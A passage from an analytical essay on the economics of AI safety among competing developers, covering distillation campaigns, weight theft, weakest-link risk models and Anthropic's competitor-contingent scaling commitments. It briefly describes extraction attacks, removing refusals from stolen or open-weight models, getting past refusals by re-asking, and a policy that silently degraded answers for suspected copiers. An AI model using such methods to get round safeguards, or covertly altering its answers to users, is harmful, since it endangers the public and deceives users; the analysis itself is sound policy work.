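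The activity began at a low volume on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests matching an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped all of it by July 28, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI did not say how many of these attempts succeeded.

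OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson (2026) says in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Moonshot had denied in July that it used distillation to make its Kimi K3 model.

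Anthropic has also accused Moonshot. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it reported more than 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of fraudulent accounts, and said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This second accusation strengthens the case, but both accusers compete with Moonshot and outsiders cannot inspect their records.

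Infobae (2026) reports that OpenAI shared its findings with governments and, through an association of AI companies called the Frontier Model Forum, with other developers. Anthropic and Google were also potential victims, as independent researchers had tested models from all three companies and reported related weaknesses. OpenAI had reason to help them because it would still have faced a stronger Moonshot if Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Claude instead. Developers whose models could be copied therefore share an interest in stopping distillation, even though it helps the copier.

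### Does fear of theft draw too much effort?

Suppose a theft costs the victim L, benefits the thief by G and costs outsiders E. Preventing it is worth L to the victim and L − G + E to society as a whole, so the victim values prevention more than society does whenever G is greater than E. If a theft mostly moves customers from one company to another, G is almost as large as L and society loses little. Over time, theft also does harm that this calculation leaves out, because companies that expect rivals to copy their work have less reason to invest in it.

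In the budget example, each developer spent 40 of its 60 units of effort on its own hazard and 20 on the shared one. Suppose each might also steal the other's model, with L at 100, G at 80 and E at 0. Theft starts at the same probability as the other hazards and responds to effort in the same way. A developer that counts only its own loss treats theft like its own hazard. If it spends a on each of those two and b on the shared hazard, then a = 2b as before and 2a + b = 60, so it spends 24 on its own hazard, 24 on theft and 12 on the shared hazard.

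A planner who counted everyone's loss would spend nothing on preventing the theft, because other hazards would be more urgent. Even a planner who refused to count a thief's gain as a benefit would spend only about 4. If every hazard starts at a probability of 10%, outsiders' expected loss from the shared hazard also rises from about 18 to about 91 when effort is moved away from it. A company could avoid this increase by paying for the extra security out of its product budget.

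*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay by Holden Karnofsky, is the best first-hand account of how security priorities can go wrong, though it attributes the problem to a company policy rather than to differences between rivals. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and led the development of its third version. He writes that the earlier policy set a standard called ASL-3, and that the push to meet it concentrated on a handful of security measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems.

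Karnofsky thinks this helped Anthropic build its capacity for security work, but he isn't sure that protecting weights was the best use of that capacity. He worries that the company underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small improvements that help against a wide range of threats. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant stopping even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a less demanding standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the limits on outgoing data.

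On this account, a public commitment drew effort towards protecting model weights, though fear of commercial loss may also have played a part. Karnofsky led the rewriting of the old policy, so he has a motive to find fault with it, but he also accepts some of the blame because he emphasised weight security himself. He still calls weight security extremely important, but he changed his view of the priorities because weights are so hard to protect against the strongest attackers.

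### What the public loses when someone steals a model

A stolen model can endanger people who have no stake in the developer's business. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, so a thief who takes the weights can run the model without them. The stolen model will still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can remove this behavior with further training.

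OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* makes a similar case about distillation. A student model might learn from its teacher how to find software flaws, then help with attacks the teacher would have refused. OpenAI says it has made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. In its own tests, automated attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

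Governments have their own reasons to care about copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says US limits on chip exports have left China with a growing shortage of computing power, which its developers have tried several ways to overcome. Copying can also narrow a leader's advantage, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts back on safety when it sees a rival close behind.

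If a theft would hurt outsiders as well, the planner in the budget example wants more effort against it:

| Outsiders' loss from a theft | Developer's effort against theft | Planner's effort against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 33 |

The developer spends 24 in every case because it counts only its own loss of 100. In this example, that is too much to spend on preventing theft if outsiders would lose less than about 2,150, and too little if they would lose more. So a company that was overprotecting its weights when its models could do little harm may be underprotecting them once the models can help someone build a weapon, even if its spending hasn't changed. The danger to outsiders also depends on what people can already do with freely available models.

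Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all AI developers strengthen security as their models become more dangerous. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, developers should guard against opportunistic theft. Models that could replace large teams of top researchers should have protection roughly at the fourth of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations if others don't. Karnofsky expects that Anthropic could not secure its weights against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or doing something almost as disruptive.

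Anthropic adds that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime don't need to protect their model weights from one another. They might still steal, but the recommendation is about catastrophic harm to the public, and a thief that had to apply the same safeguards as its victim would add much less to that danger. The victim would still lose some of its commercial lead, so it might want protection for business reasons.

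Part of the effort that goes into weight security is therefore due to rivalry between developers. If the two companies in the budget example could trust each other not to steal, each could move the 24 units it spends on preventing theft back to its own hazard and the shared one. Real developers would save less, because criminals and governments would still want the weights. Anthropic would set its level of security by the strongest plausible attacker outside the regime. If that attacker is a major state, no longer guarding against other developers would save very little.

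### Safety rules that cost rivals more

A company can also gain from a rival's loss without taking anything from the rival. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs go up too and the rivals stay in business. Rivals with higher costs charge more or sell less, which lets the company raise its own price.

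Suppose a leading developer sells 100 units at a price of 10, and each unit costs it 6, for a profit of 400. A new testing rule adds 1 to its cost per unit and 3 to its smaller rivals' costs, and the market price rises by 2. If the leader still sells 100 units, its profit rises to 500. Safety rules can easily have this effect because much of the cost of testing doesn't depend on a company's size. A $20 million test programme costs 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $200 million. A large developer's support for a rule that costs it money is therefore weak evidence that it is acting against its own interest.

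Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the leading developers of this kind of self-interest in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for pacing, or deliberately slowing AI development across several companies so that safety work can keep up. He had also suggested that the US government consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them and setting the pace for everyone, which he calls a cartel.

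Gomez compares it with the rating of bonds. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms whose ratings would count under its capital rules, but it never published criteria for others to qualify. The firms earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to securities backed by subprime mortgages. He also cites European carmakers, who lobbied for an exemption from competition law in 1985. They argued that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

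Cohere has its own commercial interest here. It sells independence from the large American suppliers, and has agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at roughly $20 billion, according to Observer. Fixed compliance costs also burden smaller developers more. Gomez still says the risks are real and wants the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry, according to Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*.

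The case for pacing rests on the danger AI poses. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could substantially reduce the risk. He says slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own, and that there is now much more evidence of how they fail. Some of that evidence comes from incidents involving the leading developers' own models, and the developers had commercial reasons to play those incidents down. These companies also disagree about some of what Gomez objects to. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks they don't need an antitrust exemption, according to Infocom.

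Pacing could also hurt the leaders more than their smaller rivals. If only the most capable models have to slow down, companies behind them can catch up, which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. A rule that made every developer pay for the same tests would be more likely to protect the leaders. Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, but it doesn't say how.

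Gomez's comparison with rating agencies is a stronger argument about who checks the models than about whether to slow down. Even honest evaluators could fail if AI companies chose and paid them and nobody else could qualify. That would be a reason to publish the criteria and let new evaluators apply. Leaders who are sincere about the danger could accept both changes.

### Telling protective from self-serving choices

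Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, and many measures protect both the public and the company's profits. A better test is to take the harm to outsiders that the developer says it wants to prevent, and look for the measure that would prevent it as well as the developer's preferred one while burdening competitors least. If the developer insists on a measure that burdens them more, the extra burden probably serves its own business.

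The usage rules that OpenAI announced for November 20, 2026 forbid anyone to extract its models' protected reasoning, which fits the safety argument fairly well. They also forbid customers to use its models' outputs to train AI systems that compete with its products, according to Infobae. That ban depends on whether the new model competes with OpenAI, so it applies even to a careful rival with excellent safeguards. OpenAI is entitled to protect its investment, but not all the work of enforcing this ban should count as safety effort.

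In 2026, Anthropic had a policy that could silently make some answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected that it changed the model's behaviour without telling users (Konwinski 2026, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*). An open refusal seems less harmful, since users who weren't copying anything would know not to rely on the answer, but it might prevent less copying. According to eSecurity Planet, the US agencies found that copiers tried to detect whether a developer had altered its model's behaviour, and automatically switched to other routes when blocked. Whether secrecy was justified depends on how much copying it prevented and how many honest users got worse answers, and Anthropic was in a much better position than its critics to know either.

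By this test, safety rules should depend on what a model can do rather than who made it. The criteria should be published, and developers that cannot afford the required safety testing should get public help. Small companies should not all be exempt, because their models can be dangerous too. If a leading developer supports strict safety testing but opposes helping smaller rivals pay for it, Gomez's suspicion is probably right.

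## Whether the total, the weakest or the best effort sets the risk

In the budget example, two developers each spent 20 units of effort on the shared hazard, and both got 40 units of protection. This assumes that their efforts add up, which is true of only some hazards. If a criminal can choose among several models, for example, one company's excellent safeguards won't help much while another company's model has poor ones. So the protection a developer adds with its next unit of effort depends on how the efforts combine.

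### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule the smallest contribution sets the supply, and under a best-shot rule the largest does. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) illustrates the three rules with city walls. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' combined work. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, only the height of that stretch matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

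Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the efforts of n developers. The protection X that they all get is

Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Under total effort, a developer's next unit of effort adds one unit of protection whatever the others do. Under the weakest-link rule, it adds nothing unless that developer alone has the lowest effort. Under the best-shot rule, it adds nothing unless it leaves that developer with more effort than every other. Many real cases are less extreme. Cornes (2007) also analyses "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, which lie between a plain sum and Hirshleifer's two extremes.

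### Who free rides

Varian worked out what two parties would do under each rule if each cared only about its own costs and benefits. Suppose a small developer expects to lose 100 from a shared hazard if nobody acts, and a large developer expects to lose 200. A unit of effort costs each developer 1, and X units of protection multiply the expected loss by exp(−0.1X), the same curve as in the budget example. The small developer wants about 23 units of protection, because any more would save it less than 1 per unit. The large developer wants about 30.

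If total effort sets the risk, the large developer provides all 30 units and the small one provides none. If the small developer contributed 10, the large one would cut its effort to 20 and the total would stay the same. Economists call this crowding out. In Varian's model, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost always provides all the effort.

Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can free ride, because a developer that cuts its effort also cuts its own protection. Neither developer gains by doing more than the other, so both stop at 23, the level the small developer prefers. But any lower level, including zero, is also stable if both choose it, because neither gains by raising its effort alone.

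Under the best-shot rule, one developer again does everything. Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort, with the large developer providing 30 units. But this example has a second stable outcome, in which the small developer provides 23 units. The large one can't top these up with another 7. It would have to spend 30 to reduce its expected loss from 20 to 10, so it does nothing.

| How efforts combine | Small developer | Large developer | Effort that would serve the two best |
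|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0 | 30 | 34 in total |
| Weakest link | up to 23 | the same as the small one | 27 each |
| Best shot | 0 (or 23) | 30 (or 0) | 34 by one of them |

The order of moves matters too. Under total effort, a large developer that can commit first will choose to do nothing and leave the small one to provide 23 units. The remaining risk is then twice what it would have been with 30 units. Under the weakest-link rule, both benefit if one commits first. If one developer visibly provides 23 units, the other gains by matching it, which rules out the outcomes where both do too little.

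Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these rules on people who contributed one after the other. They found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts. But taking turns makes cooperation easier in weakest-link games, because the second player can see what the first contributed. AI developers often cannot see how much effort their rivals put into safety.

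The effect of adding developers also depends on how their efforts combine. When efforts add up, a new developer identical to the others leaves the protection unchanged, although more companies now benefit from it. Under the weakest-link rule, identical developers could keep the same protection however many there were. But if safety costs some developers more than others, a larger group is more likely to include one for whom it is very expensive. Varian shows that this developer sets the level of protection for everyone.

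### Which rule fits which hazard

Deliberate misuse is closest to the weakest-link rule when several models are capable enough to help, because the attacker needs only one and can pick the one that refuses least. Theft can work the same way. A thief who doesn't care which leading model they steal will try the developer with the worst security.

Accidents are different because each developer's systems can fail separately. If pᵢ is the chance that developer i causes a disaster in a given year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

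1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If three developers have independent chances of 1%, 2% and 10% of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 12.7%, slightly less than the sum. Cutting any one developer's chance by a percentage point lowers this total risk by between 0.88 and 0.97 points, so every developer's care matters. This resembles the case where total effort sets the risk, except that a careful developer can't make up for a careless one. If the safest developer eliminated its 1% risk, the total would still be 11.8%. If the riskiest halved its 10% risk, the total would fall to 7.8%.

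Accidents are probably not fully independent, because developers use similar training methods and may make the same mistakes. Suppose the two safer developers had accidents only in years when the riskiest one did too. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would then be 10%, the same as for the riskiest developer alone, so the weakest link would again set the risk.

The best-shot rule suits a safety method that anyone can copy. If one company finds a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its operators and publishes it, a rival's less reliable method adds little. Five companies looking for it separately would waste effort unless they tried different approaches. But everyone benefits only if rivals adopt the method, which may be a burden even when the method is free. Research results often build on each other, so "better-shot" is a more accurate description than "best-shot".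 Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety work makes models more capable, so a company that publishes it may be helping others to build more dangerous systems.

### Three models and one attacker

Suppose Models A, B and C are equally good at helping with cyberattacks. Their developers have trained all of them to refuse, but dangerous requests succeed 1% of the time with Model A, 5% with Model B and 60% with Model C. An attacker who knows this will use Model C. If Model A's developer works hard and cuts its rate to 0.1%, the attacker still succeeds 60% of the time.

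An attacker who doesn't know which model is weakest might try each of them once. If the three results are independent, the chance that at least one model helps is 62.4%. Model A's improvement lowers it to 62.0%, while halving Model C's rate to 30% would lower it to 34.2%.

An attacker acting on impulse may ask whichever chatbot is already on their phone instead of comparing models. If 80% of dangerous requests go to Model A, 15% to Model B and 5% to Model C, then 4.6% of all requests succeed. Model A's improvement lowers this to 3.8%, a worthwhile gain for a popular product. But attackers who plan ahead and compare models are probably more dangerous, so the weakest-link calculation is a better guide to the worst harms. Neither calculation settles whether Model A's developer may relax its own safeguards because Model C's are so poor.

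The closest real equivalents of Model C are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that users can remove these models' safeguards, much as a thief can with stolen weights. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations either. Moonshot later released that model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

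Developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. At any level of capability, the weakest link is therefore the least protected model that anyone has released, and releasing better-protected models later doesn't change that. This makes safety work in the weeks before a release unusually valuable. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that in August 2026 Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, was holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Such work by the developer with the weakest safeguards could prevent more misuse than a much larger effort by the company with the best ones, as long as users can't easily remove the safeguards it adds.

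The rule also affects what kind of liability law would help. When efforts add up, Varian finds that a court can make the party that can prevent harm most cheaply pay for all of the harm. The other party, sure of compensation, will make no effort, but its effort isn't needed. In a weakest-link case everyone has to make an effort, so guaranteed compensation is harmful because it removes a party's reason to make one. Varian recommends a negligence rule for this case, under which the court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it have to pay.

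### How much time a lead buys

Unlike the three models in the example, real models are rarely equally capable. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker wanted, while the leading closed models (those whose weights their developers keep private) did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading US models reached 28.5. An attacker who needs the best available help still has to get it from a closed model.

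Suppose Model A is six months ahead, so for now only it can help with a certain kind of attack, and attackers make 100 serious attempts a month. After six months, Model C catches up and all the attackers switch to it.

| Model A's success rate for attackers | Successes in months 1–6 | Successes in months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no better than Model C) | 360 | 360 |
| 1% | 6 | 360 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 360 |

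While Model A is alone, cutting its rate from 60% to 1% prevents 354 successes. Cutting it further to 0.1% prevents only about five more.

How long such a lead lasts is uncertain. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, though it describes its data as imperfect.

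In July, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November on long simulated attacks. CAISI (2026) also rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with Opus 4.6, and its overall abilities level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, such as help with biological weapons.

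A lead of about half a year is useful, but in the table attackers succeed just as often in months 7 to 12 whatever Model A's developer did earlier. An attacker who plans a single attack and can wait will carry it out later. To reduce the danger after the lead ends, defenders have to find and fix weaknesses during it. Making even a tenth of the later successes harmless would prevent 36 of them, nearly seven times as many as the improvement from 1% to 0.1%. A leading developer might therefore protect the public better by giving software maintainers early access to its model and helping them use it than by slightly improving an already good refusal rate.

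Defenders may not be using the time well. In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. A critic of open release argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. But defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

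Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned the public security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. In Varian's model of attack and defence, an attacker gives up when the ratio of his cost to his gain is higher than the ratio of the defender's cost to the defender's potential loss. Cheaper attacks favour the attacker, so defenders have to write fixes and also get them to users faster.

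### When harm arrives through a partner

A careful company can still be harmed by a partner's carelessness. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied how this affects the company's own reasons to be careful. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but most airlines at the time accepted bags from connecting flights without screening them again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt and London without anyone inspecting it at either airport.

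Their example of two airlines uses numbers far higher than real ones to make the arithmetic easy to follow. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in one of its own bags. If its partner doesn't screen, there is a 10% chance that a bag transferred from the partner brings a bomb aboard. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185.

Screening costs an airline 185. If its partner screens, screening saves the airline 200, so it is worth doing. If the partner doesn't screen, the saving falls to 180, which is less than the cost, because 10% of the time a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. It is therefore stable for both airlines to screen, at a cost of 185 each, or for neither to screen, at an expected cost of 280 each. In general, if an airline faces a chance p of losing L from its own bags and a chance q from its partner's, screening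 is worth pL when the partner screens and p(1 − q)L when it doesn't.

Adding more airlines barely changes this, because one bag can destroy only one plane. If none of ten airlines screens bags, screening is still worth about 181 to each. But a computer virus can spread to every machine, so each unprotected computer adds to the risk for the others. If each of nine unprotected computers has a 10% chance of infecting the tenth, the chance that at least one infects it is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, and protecting the tenth is worth only about 77. As the number of unprotected computers grows, the value of protecting one more approaches zero.

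A disaster that ruins every developer is more like the virus than the bomb. The developer with a 1% chance of causing one faced an 11.8% chance that one of its two rivals would do so, which makes removing its own 1% worth 11.8% less to it, a fairly small discount. A developer can use its rivals' carelessness to justify skipping most of its own safety effort only if it thinks they are very likely to ruin it regardless. The discount also assumes that the loss can happen only once, as in the title of Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* (2003). If a company survives one accident and can be hurt again by the next, preventing its own accidents keeps its full value.

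Kunreuther and Heal's theory is more encouraging about groups. Suppose ten people own one computer each, and protection costs 120 per computer. If nobody is protected, protection is worth only 77 to each owner, so nobody wants to start. But once five of them protect their machines, each of the others has only four unprotected neighbours, which raises the value of protection to 131 and tips them all into protecting theirs too.

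A single large owner can also lead everyone else to protect their computers. If one company owns five of the ten computers, protecting them also stops them from infecting each other. This lowers its expected cost from 690 to 530 per computer, even if nobody else acts. The other five owners then find it worthwhile to protect theirs, and everyone's expected cost falls to 120 per computer. In a more general model, Heal and Kunreuther show that the smallest group able to bring everyone else along is also the cheapest to persuade.

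A few leading AI developers might tip others into taking care over shared hazards in this way, particularly where their systems exchange data or run each other's code. This would only work on developers that find safety worth its cost once their rivals are careful. In the computer example, protection is never worth more than 200 to an owner, so if it cost 250, no owner would buy it, however careful the others were.

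The analogy is much weaker for misuse. In the basic airline model, the chance of a bomb is fixed. But attackers who meet better safeguards at one AI company can move to another, so improvements by the leaders may send more of them to Model C. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that airlines could refuse bags from any carrier that doesn't screen. AI developers could similarly refuse to connect their systems to a careless rival's, but this wouldn't stop a criminal from running a downloaded open-weight model at home.

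## Judging a developer by the risk it adds

When criminals can use a rival's poorly protected model, whether a developer has reason to keep its own strong safeguards depends on which risk it is trying to limit. Under an absolute standard, it keeps the risk from its own models below a fixed level whatever its competitors do, while under a marginal standard it limits only its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it.

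The same model can fail one of these standards and pass the other. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe in the year after its release, and its developer's limit is 1%, so it fails the absolute standard. If the danger is that criminals will use the model to make a weapon, but a rival already sells an equally helpful one, the criminals would succeed about as often without the new model. Releasing it then adds almost no risk, so it passes the marginal standard.

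Suppose instead that the danger is the model escaping its operators' control. A rival's dangerous model doesn't make this one any safer. If rivals' systems already have a 10% chance of causing such a disaster, and the accidents are independent, the release adds 1.8 percentage points, for a total of 11.8%, and fails both standards. Other companies' carelessness is therefore a much better excuse for tolerating misuse than for risking an accident.

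Even for misuse, the excuse depends on how people choose a model. In the earlier example, dangerous requests succeeded 1% of the time with Model A, 5% with Model B and 60% with Model C. Suppose Model A's developer let its rate rise to 59%. Attackers who compare models would still choose Model C and succeed 60% of the time. But if 80% go to Model A because people ask whichever chatbot they already have, the share of all dangerous requests that succeed would rise from 4.6% to 51%.

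### The argument from total risk

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues for taking competitors into account on the grounds that society cares about the total risk from AI, whichever company causes it. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the total may not fall, because the least careful developers then set the pace. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit", which presumably includes influencing rivals and governments. Anthropic concludes that it can't promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry if nobody else does.

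The premise about total risk is hard to dispute from the victims' point of view, since the harm is the same whichever developer's model caused it. The claim that one developer's restraint achieves little is more doubtful. It is often false for accidents, as the example shows, and it depends on rivals' behaviour staying fixed. In some of the race models, a firm that visibly stops gives its rival a reason to stop too. A developer that ignores this effect will underestimate the risk it adds by continuing.

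Much therefore depends on what a developer achieves by staying at the frontier. In the accident example, the total risk is 11.8% if the developer stays and 10% if it leaves. Its research and influence would have to cut its rivals' risk from 10% to about 8.2%, or by almost a fifth, to offset the risk from its own model.

There is some evidence that a developer can have influence on this scale. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later introduced similar filters against biological weapons, according to Anthropic (2026). Nobody has measured how much these policies reduced the risk. Anthropic was also promising to meet an absolute standard at the time, and its example might have been less persuasive without that promise.

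A careful developer could also reduce the total risk by taking customers from careless ones. Suppose danger rises in proportion to use, and the developer wins half the market. Its own risk falls to 1%, because it serves only half the users, and its rivals' risk falls to 5%. The total is then about 6%, compared with 10% if it leaves, so the developer's marginal risk is negative. But a developer that mainly attracts people who would otherwise not have used AI adds its own risk without much reducing its rivals'.

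The argument is also much stronger against leaving the frontier than against a short delay or an expensive safeguard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, although it used roughly 20% more computing power. That is a large increase, but it did not force OpenAI to leave the frontier. A developer that shows it would be wrong to stop still has to explain why it can't spend more on safety while it continues.

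### How Anthropic changed its promise

Until February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it couldn't. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

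So the old standard was never fully absolute, because Anthropic could lower its initially high level of protection if others were careless. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic starts from a lower level and raises it only if other companies raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place.

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap between the two lists is widest for AI that could replace a large team of top researchers. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It also recommends controls that the developer's own chief executive couldn't bypass. Anthropic itself plans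 ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and comprehensive logs of its development work that AI will search for threats. It could complete everything on its own list and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

In an appendix, Anthropic adds competitor-contingent commitments, promises whose content depends on how capable or how careful its competitors are. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, covers three situations:

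| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it has done so |
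| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but something else keeps the overall pace flat. The promises to delay therefore don't apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but couldn't automate research on this scale.

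Anthropic's promises to delay also leave out an important case. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all build highly capable models within a few weeks of each other, and one competitor has excellent safeguards while the other has almost none. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this situation, because it isn't in the lead and one competitor is careless, even though total risk may be especially high. The promises don't apply either when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, because each requires clear or strong evidence about them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover, but it leaves the decision open.

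Conditional promises can still help where each developer would be careful if it trusted the others. In the race example where a disaster means a loss of 2,000, neither developer wanted to race alone, so a credible promise to match a careful rival could persuade both not to race. But if each waits for the other to prove itself careful, neither will be careful, even though both have kept their promises. Anthropic's promise to hold back when it has a clear lead is more useful here because it doesn't require anyone else to go first.

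Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expects little from these commitments either way. He describes them as a way to signal intentions, because Anthropic can't reliably see its rivals' safeguards or the models they use internally. He thinks a promise to pause without proof that rivals were careful could commit the company to a very large sacrifice that nobody believed was a good idea.

Anthropic has to explain itself if it relies on a comparison with rivals. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk, it must include:

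- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the marginal argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. Readers can then see how much of the case for release depends on other companies' behaviour.

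### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

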